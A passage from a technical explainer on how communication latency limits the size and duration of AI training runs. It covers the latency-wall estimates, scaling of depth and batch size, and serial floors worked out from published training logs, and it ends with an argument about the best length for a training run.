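With 100 layers and a delay of 9 microseconds, the shortest step is 3.6 milliseconds. At that speed, the 350,000 steps of a 70-billion-parameter model would take 21 minutes.

Under the Chinchilla rule, a model with $N$ parameters needs $D = 20N$ tokens, which makes the floor $80NL\tau/b$. If the developer allows a time $t$ for the run, the largest model that can finish has

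$$N_{\max} = \frac{b}{L}\cdot\frac{t}{80\,\tau}$$

parameters. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a batch of 4 million tokens, 100 layers and three months, or about 7.9 million seconds. So $b/L$ is 40,000, $80\tau$ is 0.00072 seconds, and $N_{\max}$ is about $4\times10^{14}$, or 400 trillion parameters. This run would process nearly 9 quadrillion tokens in about 2.2 billion steps.

Training compute is roughly $6ND$, which is $120N^2$ under the Chinchilla rule. Substituting $N_{\max}$ gives

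$$C_{\max} = \frac{3}{160}\left(\frac{b}{L}\cdot\frac{t}{\tau}\right)^2,$$

or about $2\times10^{31}$ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* works through the same argument with 120 layers and gets the same rounded answer.

Because of the square, the compute that fits quadruples if the batch or the time doubles, or if the depth or the delay halves. A year-long run could therefore use 16 times as much compute as a three-month run. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph regard their figure as accurate only to within one or two orders of magnitude because of this sensitivity.

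The wall also moves if developers depart from 20 tokens per parameter. The size of the largest model and its training compute are both inversely proportional to this ratio, so at 200 tokens per parameter the wall is at about $2\times10^{30}$ FLOP. Using fewer tokens per parameter raises the wall, but Epoch AI sets this option aside because it wastes compute on an undertrained model.

### Chips start to idle long before the wall

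Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also estimated that the largest three-month run that keeps its chips busy is about $2\times10^{28}$ FLOP on Nvidia's H100 GPUs, a thousandth of the compute at the wall.

The cause is the movement of data rather than delay. Multiplying two matrices with $d$ rows and columns takes about $2d^3$ operations but only about $3d^2$ reads and writes. Halving $d$ cuts the arithmetic eightfold and the data only fourfold, so small multiplications spend a larger share of their time moving numbers. An H100 can do about 300 multiply-and-add operations in the time it takes to move one byte to or from its main memory. At one byte per number, the arithmetic and the data movement take equal time when $d$ is about 900. Larger runs push the matrices on each chip below this size. For a run to finish in a fixed time, the number of chips has to grow in proportion to compute, which grows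 as the square of the model's size. The arithmetic in one layer for one batch grows only about in proportion to the model's size, so each chip's share shrinks.

In the simulations, the threshold was the point where a chip's output fell below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. The older A100 reached it at $3\times10^{28}$ FLOP, slightly more than the H100, because the H100 improved on the A100's arithmetic speed more than on its connections.

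A developer can go past this threshold by paying for more chips. Each chip's output falls only with about the cube root or fourth root of their number, so the cluster as a whole still gets faster. Once latency is the limit, doubling the number of chips halves the output of each one and the run finishes no sooner, so adding chips can't fit a larger run into the allowed time. Cost matters well before that point. At 2024 rental prices, a $10^{30}$ FLOP run would cost over a trillion dollars even if its chips were kept busy.

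Latency also starts to leave chips idle in runs somewhat smaller than the largest that fits in the time. To keep every stage of a pipeline busy, the batch must be split into about $2L$ pieces, and the chips for each layer perform six multiplications on each piece, including those for the parameter gradients. Each step then takes $12L\tau$ instead of $4L\tau$. The largest model that keeps every stage busy is therefore a third of the size and uses a ninth of the compute, or about $3\times10^{30}$ FLOP.

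### A second estimate

In its study of whether training could keep growing until 2030, Epoch AI estimated that latency limits a training run to between $3\times10^{30}$ and $10^{32}$ FLOP. This range includes Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's figure, but the two estimates use very different inputs.

Epoch AI allowed nine months and started from a batch of 60 million tokens, a rumored figure for GPT-4. It counted four multiplications per layer instead of two, each with a delay of 13.7 microseconds, of which 4.5 were inside the chip and 9.2 were for the exchange among eight GPUs. That comes to about 110 microseconds per layer per step, compared with 36 in the other calculation. It also assumed that the number of layers grows as the cube root of the number of parameters. With the per-layer delay rounded up to 120 microseconds, the largest model had 700 trillion parameters and used $6\times10^{31}$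 FLOP, which implies about 850 layers.

The two estimates agree mainly because large differences in their inputs cancel. Under the square rule, a batch 15 times larger raises the limit 225-fold, and three times the duration raises it ninefold. The longer delay per layer lowers it about 11-fold, and the extra depth lowers it about 70-fold. Together, these changes raise the limit only about 2.5-fold, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

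Epoch AI then added the delay between servers, which grows with the logarithm of the number of participating servers in the usual tree-shaped network. For a cluster of 300 million H100s that splits each layer 2,000 ways, the delay came to about 50 microseconds per multiplication, which lowered the limit to $7\times10^{30}$ FLOP.

### Growing batches and growing depth

Both calculations depend on how $b/L$ changes as models grow. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that, in the models Hoffmann and colleagues trained for the Chinchilla study, the number of layers grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.27. At 400 trillion parameters, that pattern gives nearly 800 layers rather than 100. They kept $b/L$ constant because they expected the batch to grow at about the same rate, as the cube root of the number of parameters, though they described the evidence for this as weak.

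Their appendix works out what happens if the two growth rates differ. Suppose the batch size grows as compute to the power $\alpha_b$ and depth as compute to the power $\alpha_L$, starting from a run of $C_0 = 3\times10^{23}$ FLOP with 4 million tokens and 100 layers. If $C_{\text{fixed}}$ is the wall for a constant $b/L$, the new wall is

$$C_{\max} = C_0\left(\frac{C_{\text{fixed}}}{C_0}\right)^{1/(1-2\alpha)}, \qquad \alpha = \alpha_b - \alpha_L.$$

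Since parameters grow as the square root of compute, a depth exponent of 0.27 in parameters is 0.135 in compute. Putting the different batch-size rules into the formula gives these walls for a three-month run:

| Growth of the batch | Power of compute | Latency wall (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| None: stays at 4 million tokens | 0 | $5\times10^{29}$ |
| Cube root of parameters (baseline) | 0.17 | $8\times10^{31}$ |
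| Zhang and colleagues | 0.24 | $2\times10^{33}$ |
| Schaipp | 0.28 | $5\times10^{34}$ |
| DeepSeek | 0.33 | $2\times10^{36}$ |

The choice of batch-size rule changes the latency wall by more than six orders of magnitude, far more than any plausible change in run length would. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph give a similar figure for DeepSeek's rule, $3\times10^{36}$ FLOP, and note that such a run would use more energy than the world uses in a year. If DeepSeek's rule held up to that scale, the latency wall would therefore not matter in practice.

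There is no evidence for any of these rules near this scale. A $2\times10^{33}$ FLOP run would process over three million times as many tokens as the largest run behind Zhang's exponent. The batch size might also stop growing. If it levelled off at the 17 million tokens that Merrill and colleagues measured while depth kept increasing, the limit would be about $5\times10^{30}$ FLOP.

Faster-growing batches also raise the run size at which chips start to idle. With Zhang's rule, Epoch AI found that this size rises from $2\times10^{28}$ to about $3\times10^{30}$ FLOP.

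### How deep a model needs to be

If depth could stay at 100 layers while the batch grew at the baseline rate, the same formula would give a limit of about $2\times10^{35}$ FLOP. The limit therefore depends on whether larger models need more layers, and in 2024 Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little research on that question.

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, split the Chinchilla formula's penalty for too few parameters into one term for width (the length of the lists of numbers that pass between layers) and one for depth (the number of layers). They fitted the new formula to about 200 data points from the Chinchilla models. The width penalty was inversely proportional to width to the power 0.98, and the depth penalty to depth to the power 1.2 ± 0.3. Doubling the number of layers therefore roughly halves the part of the loss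 due to having too few.

Liu and colleagues also found that in Pythia, a set of smaller language models, the first and last layers changed the lists of numbers a great deal, while the middle layers each made a small adjustment of about the same size. These adjustments were smaller in deeper models, and successive ones pointed in largely unrelated directions. The researchers concluded that most layers do similar work and that adding more reduces the error mainly by averaging, rather than by building more abstract concepts on top of simpler ones.

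Their fit implies a best shape for a given size. The number of parameters is roughly proportional to width squared times depth, and the loss is lowest when the two penalties shrink in proportion to each other. With the fitted exponents, the best depth grows as the number of parameters to the power 0.29, or between 0.25 and 0.35 given the uncertainty in the depth exponent alone. This is close to the 0.27 that Hoffmann and colleagues used in practice. However, the fit is not an independent check on their choice, because the data come from those same models, in which width and depth mostly grew together.

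Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, trained 30 networks of 17 million to 7 billion parameters and found that the best depth grew as compute to the power 0.12 and the best width as compute to the power 0.34. In their largest comparison, a 64-layer model had a loss 0.12 higher than a 32-layer model of about the same size, which is a big difference for language models. Using their depth exponent roughly doubles the baseline wall, to $1.5\times10^{32}$ FLOP. Together, the two exponents imply that the number of parameters should grow as compute to the power 0.8, compared with 0.5 under the Chinchilla rule. The networks may have trained on too little text for these exponents to apply to production models, so the comparison between the 32-layer and 64-layer models is the more useful result.

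Developers seem to manage without much extra depth. GPT-3 had 96 layers in 2020, and *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (2026) reports that most current practical models have fewer than about 80. Epoch AI cites experiments that removed up to half of the middle layers from trained models with only a small loss of performance. This fits Liu's account, because if layers work as a group by averaging, removing some of them should do limited damage. But the experiments don't show that a model could learn equally well with half the layers from the start.

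### Faster connections

The size of the largest possible run is inversely proportional to the square of latency, so a tenfold cut in latency would allow a run a hundred times larger. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think a tenfold cut is about the most that anything like present technology could achieve, since it would make the whole delay only a few times longer than one access to a chip's main memory. Progress has been poor, and Epoch AI found that latency had improved less since Nvidia's V100 GPU came out in 2017 than any other hardware measure it considered.

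A different mix of improvements raises the earlier threshold, where chips start to idle. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simulations of H100s, cutting all delays tenfold raised it from $2\times10^{28}$ to $10^{29}$ FLOP. Connecting every chip at the speed of NVLink, Nvidia's fast link within a server, raised it to $4\times10^{29}$. Doing both raised it to $5\times10^{31}$.

To speed up communication between servers, Epoch AI suggests direct connections instead of a tree network, larger groups of chips on fast links, and better communication software. Nvidia's newer GB200 NVL72 system joins 72 GPUs by NVLink, while Epoch AI's calculation assumes groups of eight. If the other figures in the formula stayed the same, groups of 72 would cut the 50-microsecond delay only to about 42, because most of the remaining delay comes from the links between groups and from the chips themselves. The main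 benefit of larger groups is therefore that they can move more data.

The fastest steps that ordinary methods can reach are much slower than the formula's minimum. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, simulated training a 70-billion-parameter model on H100s with batches of about 4 million tokens. The usual layout used 4,096 GPUs and took 2.10 seconds per step. A layout designed for speed used 32,768 GPUs and took 0.56 seconds, about 150 times the 3.6 milliseconds in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's calculation. Splitting the model further did not help, but Min never divided a single 4,096-token sequence among groups of chips, which explains part of the gap. If 0.56 seconds were the minimum for every model, a three-month run would fit only 14 million steps. At the same batch size, that is enough to train a model of about 3 trillion parameters with about $10^{27}$ FLOP. Reaching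 $2\times10^{31}$ FLOP would require much finer splitting than developers now use, as well as more chips.

### Running layers at the same time

In practice, the layers have to be computed one after another only if the result must be exact. Mathematicians have long known how to compute the backward pass through $L$ layers in about $\log_2 L$ rounds, or seven for 100 layers, by combining neighboring layers in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on. Fagnou, Caillon and colleagues (2025) explain in *Accelerated Training through Iterative Gradient Propagation Along the Residual Path* why nobody does this for large models. Ordinary backpropagation multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix at each layer, while the parallel method multiplies matrices together. This takes roughly 10,000 times as much arithmetic for a network 10,000 numbers wide.

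Fagnou and colleagues' method approximates the gradient. In modern networks, each layer adds its output to its input instead of replacing it, so part of the gradient can skip past layers unchanged. The first estimate uses only this shortcut and takes almost no time. Each further round lets the gradient pass through one more layer's calculation, and all the layers do their part simultaneously. The result is exact after as many rounds as there are layers, but Fagnou and colleagues found that a handful of rounds came close. Their largest model had 124 million parameters.

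The forward pass still runs in order under this method. Even if the backward pass took no time, the minimum serial time would only halve, which would quadruple the compute of the largest run that fits in the fixed time.

Jiang, Cyr and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Parallel Training for Transformers*, approximated both the forward and backward passes with a technique from physics simulation that treats the layers as successive moments in a smoothly changing process. Each chip takes a block of layers and starts from a guess about what the earlier layers will produce. The chips then measure the mismatches between blocks and correct the guesses with a rough pass that uses, for example, only every fourth layer. For a 128-layer network, this shortens the main chain of layers computed in sequence from 128 to 32, and the rough pass can also run in parallel. The speedup increased with depth, though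 for small problems on two GPUs the method was sometimes slower than ordinary training.

The approximation introduces a consistent error into the gradient. The error did no harm early in training, but later the loss stopped improving as it should. Jiang and colleagues built a warning signal for this and then switched to exact, in-order training, which restored normal progress. In a 128-layer BERT language model, the signal came at about the 70,000th batch. By Amdahl's law, if half of the steps have to run in order, the method cannot cut the minimum training time by more than half.

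Liu's findings suggest that this may be a lasting problem. If successive layers push in unrelated directions, there is no smooth path for a rough pass that skips most of them to follow. But layers that each make a small, independent correction suit a method like Fagnou's, which starts by assuming that most of the gradient skips past them. No one has yet tested either method on a model of current size.

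A more radical option is to give every layer its own training goal, so that no gradient has to travel back through the network. Layer 1 can then update and start on the next batch while layer 2 is still working on the previous one. In principle, depth would then no longer add to the minimum serial time. *Contrastive Forward-Forward* (2025) reports training about 1.8 times faster than with backpropagation on two GPUs, but for an image model with only two layers. Fagnou and colleagues judge that such methods often lose too much performance to be practical.

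### Running steps at the same time

The Chinchilla rule assumes fresh text, but high-quality human writing is finite, and training repeatedly on the same text may raise the number of steps. Min studied this case for a developer with plenty of chips. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a billion tokens of text, the best batch held about 260,000 tokens, while rules for fresh text give batches three to five times as large. Small batches probably help because their noise makes it harder for the model to memorize the text.

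Training with small batches and many passes over the data takes a great many steps. Min extrapolated to a 70-billion-parameter model with 10 trillion tokens of text and got 214 passes in batches of about 6 million tokens, or 340 million steps. These would take 22.6 years at 2.10 seconds per step and about six years at 0.56 seconds. Min presents the extrapolation only as an illustration, and the experiments went no further than 1.5 billion parameters and 3 billion tokens of text. In the smaller experiments, short deadlines favored larger batches, but with more time a small batch on 16 GPUs beat a large one on 64.

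Min also tested DiLoCo, a method for getting some of the benefit of small batches while using many chips. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model on small batches for 32 steps, and then all the groups combine their changes. The groups run in parallel, but each group's own steps still run in order. With the number of sequential steps held equal, DiLoCo did not reliably lower the loss, but it did raise the score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages. The DiLoCo model scored 42.7% after 3,815 steps, while a model trained normally with the same total batch size needed 5,722 steps to reach 43.2%. On that test, DiLoCo cut the number of sequential steps by up to about a third, but the model trained normally for longer had the lower loss, 3.122 against 3.139.

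## How long training runs last, and how near they are to the serial floor

With unlimited chips, a 70-billion-parameter model could in principle finish its 350,000 training steps in roughly 20 minutes to an hour, depending on which estimate of the delay per layer is right. Developers train large models for weeks or months, and the runs have been getting longer.

### The record

Epoch AI estimates that the wall-clock time of frontier training runs (elapsed time, however many chips are working) has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, which doubles it roughly every two years. The estimate is based on 38 frontier language models with an estimated training time. Epoch AI counted a model as frontier if it was among the five with the most training compute when it came out. It fitted a straight line to the logarithm of training time against publication date, which assumes steady percentage growth.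 To see how much the result depended on which models were in the sample, it refitted the line to random resamples of the 38. In 90% of the fits, growth was between 1.3-fold and 1.5-fold a year.

That range does not account for bias in the sample. The fit could only include models with an estimated training time, and if developers are more secretive about their longest or shortest runs, the trend line is off by an unknown amount. Individual runs also differ considerably from the trend. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) gives 90 to 100 days for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, took 72 days. Epoch AI expects the trend to reach about nine months, roughly the longest run it thinks worthwhile, around May 2027. Extrapolating back from there puts the trend at about 65 days when GPT-4 was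 released and 100 days when Llama was, so GPT-4 trained for about 50% longer than the trend and Llama for over 25% less.

A language model from Johns Hopkins University trained for 21 days in 2010. It is one of the first entries in Epoch AI's longer series, which covers notable models of all kinds since that year. Run length in that series grew only 1.2-fold a year. Llama 3.1 405B trained 3.4 times as long as the Johns Hopkins model and did almost 700 million times as much arithmetic, so nearly all of the increase in arithmetic came from more and faster chips. Longer runs have mattered more lately, and Epoch AI credits them with about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018.

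The growth in chips also means that an old run would now be quick to repeat. Lee estimates that Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Atlanta could do about 70 runs the size of GPT-4's in the 90 to 100 days that the original took. A single run would take about 31 hours if the whole site could work on it without losing efficiency. But Lee's estimate is for many runs side by side and counts only arithmetic, so it does not show that anyone could speed up one run that much. Calculating how far a run was from its serial floor also requires the number of steps and layers.

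### K2-Horizon's training stages

The companies behind the strongest closed models do not publish their batch sizes or step counts. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports both for six models of 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters. Its developers, the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, also released the training logs and saved copies of the models from every stage. The largest is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 23 billion parameters for each token, while the 32-billion-parameter model uses all of its parameters.

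Training went through several stages, each starting from the parameters the previous one produced. Pretraining, the first and largest, taught the model to predict text. Mid-training continued with more carefully chosen text and longer documents. The flagship then went through reinforcement learning (RL), in which it attempted tasks and was updated to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Supervised fine-tuning then trained it on demonstrations of good work. The 32-billion-parameter model had no RL stage.

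| Stage | 32B: tokens | 32B: steps | 375B: tokens | 375B: steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 21.9 trillion | 1,100,000 | 15.1 trillion | 450,000 |
| Mid-training | 1.9 trillion | 95,500 | 1.9 trillion | 57,000 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 270 billion | up to 13,600 | 330 billion | up to 9,800 |

The batches in the first two stages held 19.9 million tokens for the 32B model and 33.6 million for the flagship. The fine-tuning step counts are estimates based on the same batch sizes, since the team says it kept the mid-training recipe. But for two of the smaller models, the reported steps imply fine-tuning batches about five times larger, so the true step counts may be lower.

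RL takes far fewer steps. The flagship's developers trained five copies on different kinds of task and then merged them. The copy trained to use software tools took 100 steps and the one trained for web search took 40, with about 2,000 attempts per step.

Post-training, meaning everything after mid-training, took 13.3 days for the flagship, with 4.7 for RL and 8.6 for fine-tuning. It took 14.1 days for the 7B model, 13.2 for the 3.7B model and 3.6 for the 0.9B model. A model with a hundredth of the flagship's parameters therefore spent about as long in post-training as the flagship. These running times leave out the gaps between stages, when the team prepared data, ran experiments or waited for chips, so the calendar time was longer.

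### The serial floor of the 32B model

The 32B model has 64 layers. Using Epoch AI's figure of 110 microseconds per layer per step, its shortest possible step is

$$64 \times 110\ \mu\text{s} \approx 7.0\ \text{milliseconds},$$

and 1.1 million such steps take about 7,700 seconds, or a little over two hours. With Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's shorter delay of 36 microseconds per layer, they take 42 minutes.

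The way the team divided the work ruled out anything close to that. Each batch held 2,432 sequences of 8,192 tokens. The team split the model's matrices between two GPUs and did not split sequences during pretraining, so each pair of GPUs needed at least one whole sequence, which limited the run to 4,864 GPUs. By the usual formula, the run needed about $4.2\times10^{24}$ FLOP, and Nvidia's H200, the GPU the team used, can do about $10^{15}$ operations a second at the precision used for training. Even at that speed without a pause, 4,864 of them would have taken ten days to finish pretraining, over a hundred times the serial floor. At 40% of that speed, they would have taken 25 days.

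Most of the difference is therefore arithmetic that more chips could have shared. A 30-day run takes about 2.4 seconds per step, of which 7 milliseconds, or 0.3%, is delay that extra chips cannot remove. To do all the arithmetic in two hours, the team would have needed about half a million H200s at full speed, with some 225 sharing each sequence instead of two. In practice it would have needed many more, because chips slow down when each has only a little work.

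The team split even the flagship's matrices at most eight ways, because only the fast links within an eight-GPU server can carry the traffic that splitting a matrix creates. It also chose not to put different layers on different chips, because the idle time would have outweighed the memory saved.

Two hours is also too optimistic as a target, and a week is a more realistic minimum with present methods. In Min's simulations of a 70-billion-parameter model, the fastest ordinary layout took 0.56 seconds per step. At that speed, the 32B model's 1.1 million steps would take about a week. This is only a rough guide, because the simulated model was about twice as large and its batches about a fifth the size.

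The later stages were even further from their floors. At the flagship's shortest step time of 6.7 milliseconds for 61 layers, 9,800 fine-tuning steps would take about 66 seconds. They took 8.6 days, about 11,000 times as long. If the batches were larger than the table assumes, there were fewer steps and the floor was lower.

RL differs because the time goes into producing the model's attempts, or rollouts, rather than into updates. A hundred updates would take less than a second at the serial floor. The flagship's RL took 4.7 days because the model had to produce each rollout one token at a time and often had to wait for a search engine, a program or a simulated user to respond. The serial floor in this formula doesn't include the time for either.

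### Steps that had to be repeated

Some steps in a long run do not count toward the finished model. During pretraining, the loss sometimes jumps suddenly, which the K2 Team calls a spike. Many spikes pass within a few steps, but if one persists, the run has to restart from a saved copy of the parameters. The team saved a copy about every 250 steps and went back to an earlier one if restarting from the latest did not help.

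The 32B run restarted 13 times from a saved copy older than its latest one, never going back more than 2,747 steps, so it repeated at most about 36,000 steps, or 3% of its pretraining. The flagship run did this 40 times. Near step 199,555 its loss jumped from about 0.9 to 18. The team restarted from step 199,500, but the loss usually spiked again at almost the same step until they went back to step 196,000. The problem then recurred at a later step, and the team restarted from step 200,500 more than forty times before they went back to step 200,000 and the run got past the problem.

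Repeated steps lengthen the serial part of a run because they also have to happen in order. At K2-Horizon's speed, they add some days of computing. A run near the floor would also be hard to supervise. The flagship's loss monitor checks for trouble every 30 minutes, but at the shortest possible step all 450,000 steps would finish in about 50 minutes. Saving a copy every 250 steps would mean writing the whole model to storage every 1.7 seconds.

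### Developers choose the number of steps

Both models of the Japanese LLM-jp-4 project have 32 layers and trained on the same text in their first phase of pretraining. The smaller one used batches half the size, so it took twice as many steps and its serial floor is twice as high.

The table below applies the 110-microsecond figure to both families. The floors for the mixture-of-experts models (K2-Horizon 375B and LLM-jp-4 32B) are probably a little too low, because sending tokens to their experts adds a message to most layers.

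| Pretraining run | Layers | Tokens | Batch (tokens) | Steps | Serial floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon 0.9B | 28 | 5.0 trillion | 8.4 million | 600,000 | 31 minutes |
| K2-Horizon 3.7B and 7B | 36 | 21.9 trillion | 19.9 million | 1,100,000 | 73 minutes |
| K2-Horizon 32B | 64 | 21.9 trillion | 19.9 million | 1,100,000 | 129 minutes |
| K2-Horizon 375B | 61 | 15.1 trillion | 33.6 million | 450,000 | 50 minutes |
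| LLM-jp-4 8B, first phase | 32 | 6.3 trillion | 2.1 million | 3,000,000 | 176 minutes |
| LLM-jp-4 32B, first phase | 32 | 6.3 trillion | 4.2 million | 1,500,000 | 88 minutes |

One of the smaller models has the longest floor, and the largest model has one of the shortest. This is consistent with the idea that larger models need more steps at minimum, because none of these developers was trying to minimise steps. Under the Chinchilla rule, the K2-Horizon 32B model would have needed about 640 billion tokens, or 32,000 steps at the same batch size. The team used 34 times as many steps.

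The flagship's developers doubled its step count by halving the planned batch size, based on tests with three small models. They had first planned 225,000 steps with batches of 67 million tokens, close to the 63 million that DeepSeek had used for a run of similar length. The tests compared a scaled-down version of the planned batch with one about half as large, tuning the learning rate separately for each. The smaller batch reduced the final training loss by 2.7% to 5.1%. The benefit was much weaker on text held back from training, where the loss fell by 1.1% for one model and 0.4% for another, and rose by 0.1% for the third.

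Someone racing to finish would want better evidence than that before doubling the number of steps. But for a developer with a fixed number of chips, the extra steps add almost no time. Each step processes half as much text, so the total arithmetic stays the same, and the added delay is a few milliseconds per step. A small batch adds much time only when the developer has enough chips for these delays to matter. The step counts in published runs therefore mostly reflect which batch size the developers thought would give the best model, and can be far above the minimum.

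Long runs also let developers change the training data partway through. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM-jp-4* that new datasets and better ways of selecting text keep appearing while a model trains. They began with the best collection they had and switched to an improved one for the second phase, which added another 4.2 trillion tokens. The K2 Team did the same with its flagship model after 210,000 steps. To help the model adjust, it gradually raised the learning rate again over the first 1,000 steps of the new phase.

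### Frontier runs without published logs

Neither project is a guide to the largest runs. The K2-Horizon 32B model used about a ninth of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, which is more than two years old. A company training a much larger model might use more tokens, more layers, larger batches and far more chips. Outsiders can't calculate the serial floor of such a run without those numbers.

Suppose a secret run trains a 100-layer model, whose shortest possible step is 11 milliseconds, for three months. For the floor to account for even a tenth of that time, the run would need about 70 million steps, over sixty times as many as the K2-Horizon 32B model took. It would process about 1,400 trillion tokens with batches of 20 million, or about 140 trillion with batches the size of LLM-jp-4's smallest. The second figure is less far-fetched, but a company with enough chips to worry about delay would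 have little reason to use batches that small.

The practical limit is closer. The 14 million steps that fit into three months at Min's fastest speed are only 13 times as many as the K2-Horizon 32B model took. A company that wanted very long training with moderate batches could reach that limit with ordinary methods. To go further, it would have to divide the work more finely or use larger batches. The public logs don't show whether any company has reached the limit.

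The length of the final run is also a poor guide to how long a model takes to develop. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses new evidence that became available after two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed on the stock market. Before the final run, companies use compute for experiments at various scales, for generating synthetic text and for models they never release. Some of that work has to happen in order, because a developer cannot choose the final recipe until the experiments are finished. K2-Horizon's pretraining data included about 10 trillion synthetic tokens, and its training timeline leaves out the time spent producing them.

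## Why developers stop after months

A developer that trained for a year instead of three months would get four times as much arithmetic from the same chips. Runs that long are very rare, although the serial floors of the published runs are a few hours at most. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) suggests that this is because a run that starts later can use better chips and algorithms, so beyond some length a developer is better off waiting to start.

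### The value of waiting

Suppose a developer has a fixed sum to spend on chips and wants the best possible model by a deadline $T$. The developer buys the chips at time $S$ and trains on them until the deadline. The speed that a dollar buys grows steadily as $H_0e^{gS}$, where $g$ is the yearly rate of improvement. Each dollar therefore buys a total amount of arithmetic equal to

$$F = H_0 e^{gS}\,(T-S).$$

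A later start raises the first factor and lowers the second. The derivative with respect to $S$ is zero when $g(T-S) = 1$, so the best length for the run is

$$L = T - S = \frac{1}{g}.$$

If chips improve at a rate of 0.28 a year, waiting a week gets a developer chips that are about 0.5% faster for the same money. The wait shortens a two-year run by about 1%, so the developer should start now, but it shortens a five-year run by only 0.4%, so there the developer should wait. The gain and loss balance for a run of about 3.6 years, whatever the deadline.

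The optimum is fairly flat. With the same money and deadline, a run of length $L$ does $gLe^{1-gL}$ times as much arithmetic as the best one, which is 82% at half the best length and 74% at twice the best length.

### Budgets, algorithms and new chips

Sevilla and colleagues first considered only improvements in chips. Earlier work had found that computing speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, which gives a growth rate of 0.28 per year and a longest worthwhile run of 3.6 years.

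Budgets have grown much faster than chips have improved. The compute in the largest runs had been doubling every 6.3 months, a continuous growth rate of 1.31 a year. Better chips account for 0.28 of that, and Sevilla and colleagues attribute the remaining 1.03 to rising spending. A developer who can raise more money by waiting gains from both trends. The two gains multiply, so their rates add, and the best run length falls to 1/1.31 years, or 9.1 months.

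Better ways of designing and training a model reach the same result with less computation. A run largely keeps the methods it started with, so developers can also gain by waiting for better algorithms before they start. Sevilla and colleagues used an older estimate that the compute needed for a given result had fallen 44-fold in seven years, a continuous rate of 0.54 a year. Accounting for improvements in both chips and algorithms, the best length for a training run is 1.2 years. Including growth in budgets shortens it to 6.5 months.

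These figures assume that the developer buys all the chips at the start. But a developer can save a half-trained model, add chips and resume. Money that arrives after a run begins can still buy chips for it, so a growing budget is no longer a reason to wait. Budget growth cancels out of the equation, and the answer, counting only chips and budgets, is again 3.6 years.

In May 2026, Epoch AI added the case in which a developer can add chips during the run but cannot change the algorithms. Write $g_H$, $g_I$ and $g_S$ for the rates of improvement in chips, budgets and algorithms, and $G$ for $g_H + g_I$. The best length then satisfies

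$$\left(1+\frac{g_S}{G}\right) g_H L + \frac{g_S\,g_I}{G^2}\left(e^{GL}-1\right) = 1.$$

When $g_S$ is zero, this reduces to $L = 1/g_H$, as before. With the rates above, the solution is about 10.2 months. That is longer than the 6.5 months for a developer who buys everything at the start, because starting early no longer means giving up money that arrives later. It is shorter than the 1.2 years without budget growth, because chips added later have to run the old recipe.

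| What improves | Chips | Rate per year | Longest worthwhile run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | bought at the start | 0.28 | 3.6 years |
| Chips and algorithms | bought at the start | 0.82 | 1.2 years |
| Chips and budgets | bought at the start | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
| Chips, budgets and algorithms | bought at the start | 1.85 | 6.5 months |
| Chips and budgets | added during the run | 0.28 | 3.6 years |
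| Chips, budgets and algorithms | added during the run | no single rate | 10.2 months |

The last row is closest to the position of a large developer whose clusters grow while its models train.

### What more recent rates imply

The 44-fold estimate came from image-recognition models, and Sevilla and colleagues suspected that it was too slow. In 2025 Epoch AI repeated the calculation with 3-fold algorithmic progress a year and 1.35-fold progress in chips. The formula needs the logarithms of these yearly multiples:

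$$g = \ln 3 + \ln 1.35 = 1.10 + 0.30 = 1.40, \qquad L = \frac{1}{1.40}\ \text{years} = 8.6\ \text{months}.$$

Uncertainty about the rates gives a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Most of that uncertainty comes from algorithms, which Epoch AI estimates improve between 2-fold and 6-fold a year.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Longest worthwhile run |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 12.1 months |
| 3-fold | 8.6 months |
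| 6-fold | 5.7 months |
| 10-fold | 4.6 months |

Faster progress shortens training runs only slowly, because their length depends on the logarithm of the rate of progress. Algorithms would have to improve 40-fold a year to bring that length down to three months.

Epoch AI left budgets out of the update because it thinks developers can, with some engineering effort, add newly bought chips during a run. The 2026 scenario shows that budgets still matter in that case, because a growing cluster makes an old recipe more costly. Combining the newer rates for chips and algorithms with the 2022 rate for budgets gives about 6.6 months.

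A different kind of measurement points to slower progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each year's public recipe and each year's public text collection from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given test score 12-fold, and better model recipes cut it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they come to about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Combined with 1.35-fold yearly progress in chips, the best length for a training run would be about 13 months. But these runs used at most $10^{19}$ FLOP, less than 1/400,000 of the compute used for K2-Horizon's 32B model. Patel and Han think careful data selection may matter less for large models, and that model research mainly helped by making larger runs possible.

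The split between data and recipe matters to the argument for waiting because developers can switch to better text partway through a run, as the LLM-jp and K2 teams did. If switching didn't disrupt training, better data would be no reason to wait, and the small-scale rates for recipes and chips alone would allow a run of nearly two years. Switching does disrupt training somewhat, since the K2 Team had to raise the learning rate gradually again afterwards. Still, the 3-fold figure probably overstates how much a developer gains by waiting.

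### Is progress speeding up?

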